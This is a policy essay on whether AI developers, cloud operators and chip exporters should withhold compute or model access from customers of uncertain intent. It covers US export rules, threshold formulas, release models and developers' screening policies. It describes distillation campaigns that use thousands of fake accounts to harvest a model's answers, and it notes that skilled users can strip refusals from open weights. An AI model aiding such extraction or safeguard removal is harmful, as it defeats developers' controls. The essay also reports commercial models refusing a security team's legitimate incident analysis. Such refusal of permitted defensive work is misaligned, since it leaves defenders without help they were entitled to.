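# Whether AI Developers Should Withhold Compute or Model Access from Actors with Uncertain Intentions

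## What AI suppliers can withhold, and why intentions are hard to know

A fairly small number of suppliers control the few inputs that advanced AI depends on. Companies such as Nvidia design the specialised chips on which AI models run. Cloud operators rent out data centres full of those chips, and developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to finished models. Governments, above all the US government, license exports of the most powerful chips. All of these suppliers and regulators can withhold access by refusing a customer, limiting how much the customer gets, or cutting off a customer they already serve. The usual reason is that AI is dual-use. A model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help an intruder find them, and the computing power ("compute") that trains a translation model can also train a targeting system.

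Few people would rent compute to a group that had announced an attack on a hospital, but the decision is harder when the supplier cannot establish what a state, firm or individual intends to do. Refusing all such customers denies a useful technology to many who would have done no harm, and it may achieve little if they can get something comparable elsewhere. Supplying them may equip an attacker. The harm from supplying the wrong customer depends partly on what the supplier provided, because it can take back some inputs but not others.

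### From chips to open weights

Chips come first in the supply chain, and no single company controls them. US export rules reflect this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) places duties on the companies that fabricate and package a chip, as well as on its designer. A fabricator must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under the strictest controls unless a recognised designer vouches for its performance or the packaged chip stays under a transistor limit, which is 30 billion in the basic case. Officials can therefore stop a sale at several points, all before delivery. After delivery, the buyer owns the chip. The seller can refuse the next order or stop providing support, but it ordinarily learns nothing more about where the chip is or what it is computing.

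*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them compare chips to fissile material, a physical input whose supply a government can police. The comparison works well for the supply chain but less well for the resulting AI, because AI has uses across the whole economy and a finished model is digital and hard to detect.

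To license chips, officials need a number. The US rules use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Neural networks consist largely of these operations. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the speed on a manufacturer's datasheet usually includes the doubling already. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, their results are added together.

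For the H100, a widely used AI chip, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data, which the export formula excludes. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its computing cluster, says the figure without sparsity is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by the bit length, 8, gives 15,832. The 16-bit result is the same, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The 64-bit result is only about 4,300, but the highest result is the one that counts.

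The strictest US controls begin at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 can also fall under these controls if its area is small enough. Under a later rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit can get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse unless the applicant shows good reason to approve.

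When a company rents compute, the cloud operator keeps the chips in its own data centre and can end the contract, so this supply is much easier to reverse than a sale of chips. (Since November 2026 a US rule has required licences for some chips that serve Chinese companies this way.) But a customer who trains a model on rented chips can download it before the account closes, and the operator cannot take it back. The operator knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but it may not know what the customer is doing with them. NVIDIA's H100 offers "confidential computing", a hardware feature that the company describes as isolating the customer's entire workload. A hospital has good reason to want this for patient records, but the feature can also prevent the operator from learning the purpose of a model trained on its chips.

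A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Customers send prompts and get answers, and the provider can read the traffic and shut it off. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical treatment of release decisions, lists monitoring and withdrawal among the advantages of hosting, and the provider's access to customers' prompts among the disadvantages.

The provider cannot take back the model's answers, though, and with enough of them a customer can train its own model, a process called distillation. The customer writes many prompts in one area, such as programming, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities, even though the stronger model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, never leave the provider. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.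 Most leading providers of closed models forbid outsiders to do this, according to Liu's (2026) report for CNN, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*

The largest public accusations concern Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach without ill intent. According to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic found the campaigns by correlating internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests. The company called the labs' gains substantial but could not quantify them precisely.

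*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, widened the accusation to six firms and to billions of tokens (fragments of text) taken since late 2024. Both the agencies and a company that saw the traffic support the broad charge, but some of the detail is less reliable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, though neither had been released by then.

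Some developers publish their models' weights for download, which ends their control over who uses the models. Anyone with the weights and adequate hardware can run a model, nobody can recall the copies, and the developer cannot see what people do with them. A skilled user can even remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Commey still sees some value in such safeguards because they deter casual misusers who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Publishing weights also benefits users, who can inspect the model, adapt it, and run it without showing their data to anyone.

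Suppliers therefore have the least control at the two ends of the chain, where customers take possession of the product, and the most in the middle, where customers buy a service. But customers can use a service to obtain a model they keep, either by training one on rented compute and downloading it or by distilling one from a hosted model's answers. A supplier who plans to correct mistakes later by cutting off access needs to notice them before the customer has such a model.

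### What the supplier does not know

A supplier that calls a customer's intentions uncertain may mean several things. It may not know what the customer wants to do now. It may know that, but not what the customer will want in three years, after a change of management or government. It may trust the customer but worry about what the customer's government can compel the customer to do. It may also worry that the customer will pass on what it was supplied, through resale, carelessness or publishing a model's weights.

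Good evidence on one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others. A site visit may establish what a buyer intends now but reveal almost nothing about whether the buyer could be compelled to act differently, which depends on the law and politics of its country. Being able to cut off supply protects against a customer that later changes its intentions, but offers little protection if the customer has already passed on a trained model.

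The present aims of firms in a rival state are often easier to know than how their technology will later be used. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI want to build competitive models. Anthropic says it fears that foreign labs will then feed distilled capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. There is less public evidence that the state compels firms to share these capabilities, or that firms pass them on, than there is for distillation itself. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the distillation campaigns went ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness would not establish that the government directed the campaigns, and even direction would not establish that the military received any capabilities.

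It is hard to know what governments that are neither allies nor adversaries will want later, or how well they will guard what they buy. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how the United States tried to deal with them in its January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Trusted allies got easier access, countries of concern faced strict denials, and the rest got quotas of compute. A quota makes some sense for this last group because it limits the possible loss without requiring the supplier to judge whether a government can be trusted. Gupta and Reddie object that the tiers followed alliances and supply chains instead of any demonstrated route to a weapon. The Commerce Department announced within four months that it would rescind the framework.

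Nationality doesn't help a supplier judge a customer's intentions when the customer is the supplier's own military. An American developer may support its country's armed forces in general and still not know which operations its model will serve, because military planning is largely secret. Fox News noted reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Here, any compulsion would also come from the supplier's own government. Anthropic and the Pentagon have already clashed over who sets the limits on use.

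A supplier knows very little about an anonymous private user beyond the request itself. Gupta and Reddie contrast a terrorist group with a legitimate toxicology researcher, who could easily ask the same question. Commey distinguishes opportunistic adversaries, who misuse whatever is easy to get, from sophisticated ones, who look for a substitute when refused. Either kind can use a false name to hide who they are. According to Anthropic's evidence, 24,000 apparently separate customers were actually three companies.

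### Reading a rival's intentions

Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether states can know one another's intentions. Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and insecurity, tend to doubt that they can. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), Rosato argued that great powers cannot be confident about one another's intentions. Rosato applied this argument to the United States and China in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

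Rosato argues that intentions are hard to know because only a handful of people in any government, even a democracy, know its plans for using force, and they can lie about them. Outsiders must therefore rely on indirect signs, which Rosato rejects as unreliable. A state's goals reveal little, because a state that only wants security may seek it by destroying its rivals. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about what Imperial Germany wanted. Shared ideology is also a poor guide, since Germany fought four other liberal powers in the First World War, by Rosato's classification. So is conduct, because states rarely disarm in ways that leave them exposed, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 they could not even agree on which weapons were defensive.

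Governments also have reasons to mislead. An aggressor wants to look peaceful, and a peaceful state may want to look dangerous so that others leave it alone. Even a government that knew a rival's current plans perfectly would not know what the rival's next leaders will want. In a later book, Rosato extended the argument to supposed examples of mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States during their rapprochement, and found mistrust there too.

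Rosato concludes that intense US-Chinese competition is virtually inevitable if China completes its rise. That conclusion is stronger than the premises support, since they show only that a state cannot be confident of another's intentions. A supplier deciding on a shipment of chips rarely needs confidence and can act on a rough probability and some idea of the stakes. The argument also concerns great powers and their plans for war, whereas outsiders can examine a commercial customer's owners, accounts and business. But if a government can commandeer the customer, its intentions matter too, and they are hard to know.

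In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato's article in the journal that had published it. The best-known counter-argument in this literature concerns costly signals, and *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) sets out its logic and limits. Talk is easy for honest and dishonest senders alike, so it carries little information. An action carries information if a dishonest sender would lose more by taking it than they would gain from the pretence, even if an honest sender would lose nothing.

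Suppose a supplier initially gives a foreign buyer a 50% chance of being honest, and that 80% of honest buyers would accept regular inspections but only 20% of dishonest ones would. If the buyer accepts, the probability that it is honest rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If dishonest buyers were just as likely to accept as honest ones, the probability would stay at 50%.

Yoder's obstacles are reasons why the two percentages may be close together. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, so dishonest senders often give the friendly signal. Honest states may hold back because the available gestures tend to leave them vulnerable. If 40% of honest actors and 30% of dishonest ones accepted, the same supplier's confidence that the actor was honest would rise only from 50% to 57%. It can also be unclear what a gesture is about. For example, a government that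 opens its civilian data centres to inspectors shows little about how its army uses its own. Yoder thinks reassuring a rival is harder than convincing it of one's resolve to fight, but not impossible.

Compute suppliers can probably learn most about a customer's intentions from whether the customer accepts conditions that an honest one would hardly notice. For example, having to rent chips in the supplier's data centre instead of buying them barely inconveniences an ordinary software firm, but would badly hamper someone who planned to ship them to an army. The customer also has to keep renting to keep using the chips, which helps somewhat if its intentions change later.

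Observers may misread such signals. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries, found that political leaders sometimes ignored costly signals in favour of vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's stock of weapons. Export controls also focus on capability. Gupta and Reddie argue that compute became a proxy for danger because it is easier to measure than intent.

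They think it is a poor one. Ukrainian forces run small models on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, and there is a dataset of Chinese origin for training models to identify radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. These cases show that a narrow military system needs little compute, but they don't show how much danger the largest general-purpose models add, which are the models the thresholds are meant to catch.

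## When withholding makes sense under uncertainty

A supplier that cannot establish a customer's intentions can still make a rough estimate of how likely the customer is to be hostile. Whether that estimate justifies a refusal depends on how much harm a hostile customer could do, how much good a benign one would do, and whether the hostile one would get something comparable anyway. As a simple rule, the supplier should withhold when

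p × H × (1 − s) > (1 − p) × B

Let p be the chance that the customer is hostile, H the harm a hostile customer would do, and B the benefit of supplying a benign one. Let s be the chance that a hostile customer, if refused, would find another route to a comparable capability, such as a rival's model or theft. On average, refusal prevents harm of pH(1 − s) and gives up a benefit of (1 − p)B. The two are equal when p = B / (B + H(1 − s)), and the supplier should refuse when p is above that threshold.

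Suppose, purely for illustration, that H is 50 and B is 1. If hostile customers have no substitute, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A supplier facing 1,000 similar customers should then refuse them all if more than about 20 are hostile, even though some 980 would have done no harm. The threshold rises slowly at first as s increases, reaching only about 4% when s is 0.5. When s is 0.9, refusal prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the threshold is about 17%. A refused customer must therefore be very likely to find a substitute before that possibility changes many decisions.

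Benign customers can find substitutes too, so refusing them does less harm. If benign and hostile customers are equally likely to find one, both sides of the formula shrink by the same factor and the threshold falls back to 2%. Substitutes therefore weaken the case for withholding only when hostile customers can get them more easily than benign ones.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

The marginal risk of supplying compute or model access is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing this risk in models with open weights. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily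 new defences could counter the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but none showed on its own that open models had increased it.

The framework gives different results for different threats. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent, and a low one from automated searches for software flaws. The second finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become far better at hacking, so that finding is now mainly of historical interest. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also leaves out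 the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding, so it helps to estimate H(1 − s) but not B.

The chance of finding a substitute also varies a lot among hostile actors. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. It argues that the attackers who gain most are those capable enough to use the research but not to have produced it, a range it calls the "Goldilocks zone". A state laboratory may be above this zone and a lone amateur below it. The paper warns against considering only the most capable attackers, whom refusal affects least. A supplier applying the threshold rule should therefore estimate p, H and s separately for each group, because one average can hide a group that refusal would stop.

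More controversially, Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore one kind of substitute, the same work soon to be published by another team. Researchers often cite it as a reason that publishing does little harm. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted them to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make.

For example, suppose five suppliers face the same customers, 5% of whom are hostile, with H and B as before. Each supplier sees the other four selling and estimates s at 0.9. The threshold is then 17%, well above 5%, so each supplier correctly decides to sell given what the others are doing, and the hostile customers get access. But if all five refused, s might be only 0.2, the threshold would be about 2.4%, and refusing would be right for all of them.

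This is a good argument for asking the field-wide question when companies set industry norms or allied governments agree on export rules. It is less persuasive for a company whose rival will never join an agreement, because that company's refusal may achieve very little.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in them, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to weaken their safeguards if another developer had a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective than that rival.

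Williams and colleagues argue that such a step would add no misuse risk only if would-be attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the last is unlikely to hold. The developer must also judge a competitor's safeguards from outside, when it may struggle to measure its own. A company that profits from supplying has an incentive to overestimate s.

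Even accurate comparisons can mislead if the baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the last, each increase looks small against the newer baseline, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers use inconsistent baselines and that total risk could therefore rise undetected.

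The problem is worse for open weights, because every published model stays in the baseline permanently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to justify each open release by comparing it with the previous one. People can also make a model more dangerous after its release, for example by training away its safeguards. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats a comparison on release day as insufficient and recommends setting conditions that trigger a new evaluation.

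### Which group withholding delays

Commey's model of release decisions starts from the point that defenders need substitutes too. It concerns a laboratory that has finished a dual-use model and must decide how to release it. The laboratory can choose among four policies:

- controlled access, in which it hosts the model or otherwise decides who may use it;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets it later;
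- open weights with default safeguards;
- open weights with minimal restrictions.

A developer's decision about whether to withhold model access affects sophisticated adversaries, who look for substitutes, and opportunistic ones, who mostly do not. It also affects the many organisations and software maintainers who could use the model for protection.

In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders under controlled access each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that these times are exponential, which means that a group's chance of getting a substitute in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. The baseline rates are λS = 0.95 per year for adversaries and λD = 0.70 per year for defenders, so the average waits, 1/λS and 1/λD, are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from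 data.

The model gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ. Under controlled access, each group has the capability for a share of the discounted future equal to

λ / (λ + ρ)

With ρ at its baseline value of 0.35, that share is 73% for adversaries and 67% for defenders. The share always rises with λ, so restriction favours sophisticated adversaries exactly when λS is greater than λD. As Commey says, this follows almost immediately from the assumptions. It is useful because it shows that anyone who defends a restriction as "buying time" has to establish that it buys more time against attackers than it takes from defenders.

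The same rates give a value for s in the threshold rule. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), which for adversaries equals 1 − s. At the baseline rates, that chance after one year is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so releasing the model would add more to what defenders can do if it is equally useful to both. But adversaries may find it more useful. Commey gives an example in which they find the model five times as useful as defenders do, and release adds slightly more to what they can do even though they find substitutes four times as fast.

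Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes for a released model, so they gain nearly its full capability. A laboratory could therefore have good reason to keep restrictions that hardly slow foreign intelligence agencies, because those restrictions stop thousands of amateurs.

Commey next asks how fast adversaries must find substitutes before broad release is better than control. In a simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to capability, the threshold rate is

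λS* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

θ is how much worse releasing the model would be than controlling it if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start. With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.5, release is better if adversaries need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. With θ at 0.9, that threshold falls to about four months.

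Sometimes there is no threshold. If amateurs would do enough damage, or permanently losing control would be harmful enough, θ is 1 or more and control is better however fast sophisticated adversaries are. If release has large enough benefits, θ is zero or less and release is always better. Where a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, control does not limit that state's capability, so it can be justified only if the other harm it avoids exceeds what defenders lose.

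### A head start for defenders

Giving defenders the model first looks like a way to avoid this trade-off. It fits a broader argument in Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, for making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time before a new capability becomes widely available, instead of trying to prevent its spread. But defenders have to use that time. In Commey's model they get a head start only if they deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If they deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is

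μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would deploy before adversaries find a substitute if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. Suppose that defenders take two years on average to deploy (μ = 0.5), adversaries take three months to find a substitute (λS = 4), and the window lasts a year. Defenders then succeed about 11% of the time. A longer window barely helps, because even an infinite one gives 1/9, still about 11%. With Commey's baseline rates, under which defenders deploy in about five months and adversaries need just over a year, defenders succeed about 70% of the time in a one-year window. Helping defenders deploy faster can therefore do more than extending the embargo.

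A rival model, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), is much more favourable to such windows. It simulates a week-by-week race over software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Because the attacker's path is shorter, giving both sides a better AI model does not help the defender. When both move from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model from 2026, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's overall position hardly changes.

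Giving the new model only to the defender helps. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for that model would be about 168 days, which would lower the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Across the model upgrades they studied, giving defenders some head start was best in 80% to 95% of random draws. Withholding the model from everyone creates no such advantage, since both sides keep the older one.

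The inputs are weak because a language model, GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates while playing five kinds of security expert, and Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what delay costs a laboratory. More importantly, they assume, unlike Commey, that the attacker has only the older model until the window closes. In Commey's formula, with a 168-day window and the baseline deployment rate, the chance of a head start is 68% if adversaries have no substitutes, 58% if they find substitutes at the baseline rate, and 37% if they take three months on average to find one. A window of this length can therefore still be worthwhile when adversaries have alternatives, but a model that omits those alternatives will overestimate its value.

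### How much depends on the inputs

Commey also compared all four policies in a fuller model, in which harm grows faster than the capability gap between adversaries and defenders. At the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Controlled access is third, and open weights with minimal restrictions are last. The model capped the window at two years, so the 1.72 figure partly reflects that limit, and Commey does not offer it as a recommendation.

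Because nobody has measured most of the inputs, Commey varied thirteen of them together across 2,048 combinations and counted how often each policy performed best. Safeguarded open weights did so in 43.6% of combinations, defender-first windows in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures depend on which combinations Commey chose to test, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right.

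The results also change a great deal when the analyst allows different ranges for the same inputs. Controlled access won only 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges but 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Minimally restricted weights went from 0.5% to 10.6%. Someone who wanted to support controlled access could thus make it win more than four times as often just by widening the ranges. The study is good evidence that no policy is best everywhere, but it provides very little evidence about which policy is best for a particular AI model.

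The results are more useful for showing which disagreements matter. In the original ranges, controlled access was the better option 2.5% of the time where opportunistic misuse was in its lowest quarter and 38.2% where it was in its highest. Adversary substitution had a smaller effect, with the share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. Larger benefits from wider access cut it from 31.5% to 6.5%. People debating whether to release a model often argue about whether China or another capable rival already has an equivalent. These results suggest they should spend at least as much time on how much damage amateurs would do and how much everyone else would gain.

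Some assumptions stay fixed in every combination, including that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But if a foreign laboratory publishes a comparable model, both groups get it on the same day, and neither has an advantage in access after that. The more substitutes come from public releases, the less a supplier can learn from the difference between λS and λD.

Assuming constant rates can also mislead. If adversaries need six months on average to get a substitute, Commey's assumption implies that 39% of them have one after three months. But if they are all waiting for a rival's model that reliably arrives six months later, none have one after three months, and a three-month window protects defenders completely. Rates may also respond to the policy. Commey lets each group choose how hard to look for substitutes, but not in response to how severe the restriction is. If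 refusing a country leads it to spend more on its own chips and models, s goes up, and an estimate made beforehand will be too low.

The model also treats access as all or nothing. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes an alternative, a training method called GRAM that aims to give different users different abilities from a single training run. The paper reports a test on a fairly small model, with 800 million parameters, that learned general material and stored virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in separable modules. With such a model, a supplier could offer most customers everything except virology.

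Offering a limited version changes the threshold rule considerably. Suppose again that H = 50, B = 1 and there are no substitutes, and that the limited version keeps 90% of the benefit but only 10% of the harm. The supplier should then offer the full version if p is below about 0.2%, the limited version if p is between 0.2% and about 15%, and nothing if p is higher. In that middle range, the limited version is better than either full access or refusal, the only two options under the simple rule.

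### Reversible access and the value of waiting

So far this section has treated the supplier's decision as permanent. That is roughly right for a shipment of chips or a set of published weights, but the provider of a hosted model can supply it, watch what happens and decide again. Economists call the value of being able to do this option value. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that is too expensive to mine, in order to have the chance to mine it if costs fall. Sunstein argues that regulators who face an irreversible loss of unknown size should likewise be willing to pay something to keep their choices open. For a laboratory, this is a reason to host a new model at first, even if it expects to publish the weights eventually, because it cannot take them back once they are published.

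The option can make it worth supplying a customer whom the simple rule would refuse. If a customer has a 5% chance of being hostile, again with H = 50, B = 1 and no substitutes, permanent supply has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50, or −1.55, so the supplier should refuse. Now suppose the supplier can offer a trial in which customers do a tenth of their total good or harm, and monitoring then flags 90% of hostile customers and 5% of benign ones. Only about 0.55% of unflagged customers are hostile, well below the 2% threshold. If the supplier cuts off the flagged customers and keeps the rest, the expected value, including the trial, is about +0.43.

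The result depends heavily on how many hostile customers the monitoring catches. If it caught only half, about 2.7% of the remaining customers would be hostile. The supplier would have to cut off everyone who remained too, and would have allowed the harm during the trial for nothing.

A staged decision contains a real option only if it offers a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision at the end. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, takes these requirements from earlier management research. The study is about buyers of AI, but suppliers can apply the same tests.

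A provider may be unable in practice to cut off a customer who can return under a false name, or an allied government if doing so would cause a diplomatic row. A trial does not limit the harm if the customer can do most of the damage during it. Someone who needs one answer about a pathogen, or enough answers to distil the model, may have finished before the first review. A trial also cannot help the provider decide whether to continue access if it learns nothing from the customer's use, as may happen when attackers and legitimate security researchers send the same requests.

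Where access passes these tests, a trial also has an advantage over waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* points out that a company that waits keeps its flexibility but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. Similarly, a supplier that refuses a customer may learn more about the world in general but learns little about that customer.

### Precaution and the costs of refusal

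If the harm could be catastrophic, the threshold rule can justify refusal even when p is tiny. With H at one million and B at 1, the threshold is about one in a million, and no screening process can establish that a customer is that safe. The precautionary principle in environmental law is similar. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) supports special precautions against worst cases, partly because people underestimate how much a catastrophic loss adds to the expected harm. Applied to AI, the argument is that a supplier can reverse a refusal later but cannot undo an engineered pandemic.

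The usual reply is that refusing access is dangerous too. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every course of action creates some risk. Delay also causes irreversible losses. If a hospital's software supplier gets access to a model a month after an intruder has exploited a flaw the model would have found, it is too late to help the patients.

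An incident in July 2026 shows that withholding model access can hinder defenders. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey, the company's security team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with leading commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Nobody has established how much the refusals delayed the team. It did find a substitute, but a small organisation without the hardware or skill to run its own model might not have.

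The threshold rule can account for this. Suppose that one benign customer in a thousand would use the supply to prevent a catastrophe as large as the one a hostile customer would cause. With H at one million, the threshold rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Increasing H further doesn't lower the threshold much, because a larger H now raises the expected benefit of supplying as well as the expected harm. The supplier therefore can't decide from the size of the worst case alone, and has to compare the chance that supplying will cause a catastrophe with the chance that it will prevent one.

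The simple rule also omits the burden of enforcement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Prevention was at least partly feasible because the weapons need enriched uranium. A government that tried to keep downloaded weights from spreading would have no such physical bottleneck, so it could take on a heavy burden and still fail.

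The precautionary argument is most convincing where defence is slow or impossible and few legitimate customers need the dangerous capability. Detailed help with making a pathogen is the clearest case, since, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. With software, by contrast, programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet, and many of the people who want help finding flaws are the ones who would fix them. Refusing everyone would deny help to many defenders, so a supplier has much more to gain from identifying them.

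## How developers screen model users

Providers of hosted models can screen customers by who controls them or by how they use the model. The large developers all do some of both, but they disagree about how much weight to give ownership, especially when the customer is Chinese.

### Ownership or conduct

Anthropic has the strictest ownership rule. It already refused to sell in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to Chinese-controlled organisations anywhere in the world. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) covers any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The rule depends on the organisation's ownership, not its employees' nationality, so a French engineer at a Chinese-owned firm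 in Paris loses access.

Anthropic mainly argues that the law in countries such as China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever those companies operate and whatever their staff would prefer. If so, even a sincere promise from a subsidiary's managers gives little assurance, and ownership is better evidence of the risk. But ownership doesn't show how likely compulsion is in a particular case, and the rule treats a maker of children's games the same as a supplier of military software.

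The rule cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to an executive cited in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. That is some evidence that the security concern is sincere, since a company that didn't share it would have had less reason to give up the money. But Anthropic also said in its announcement that Chinese subsidiaries could use Claude to compete with American and allied technology companies, which is a commercial reason for the rule.

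OpenAI, by contrast, told the Financial Times in July 2026 that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but sells to some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce safeguards and monitor for misuse.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that both companies confirmed supplying advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military, though Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. The sales were legal because US export controls apply to particular organisations and places, and Singapore is not restricted.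 Google said its services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong subject to its usage policies, and conceded that geographical restrictions alone do not stop sophisticated users.

In June, OpenAI suspended access to its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model, for users affiliated with Alibaba. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026), OpenAI suspected distillation, which is training one model on another's answers, and reported the activity to the US government. The suspension supports OpenAI's claim that it can notice misuse by customers it knows. It also shows the weakness of judging users by their conduct, because these users kept whatever answers they had already collected.

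If Anthropic's account is right, its ban did not keep Alibaba out either. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is nearly twice as many exchanges as it had attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together. Alibaba had no comment, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*.

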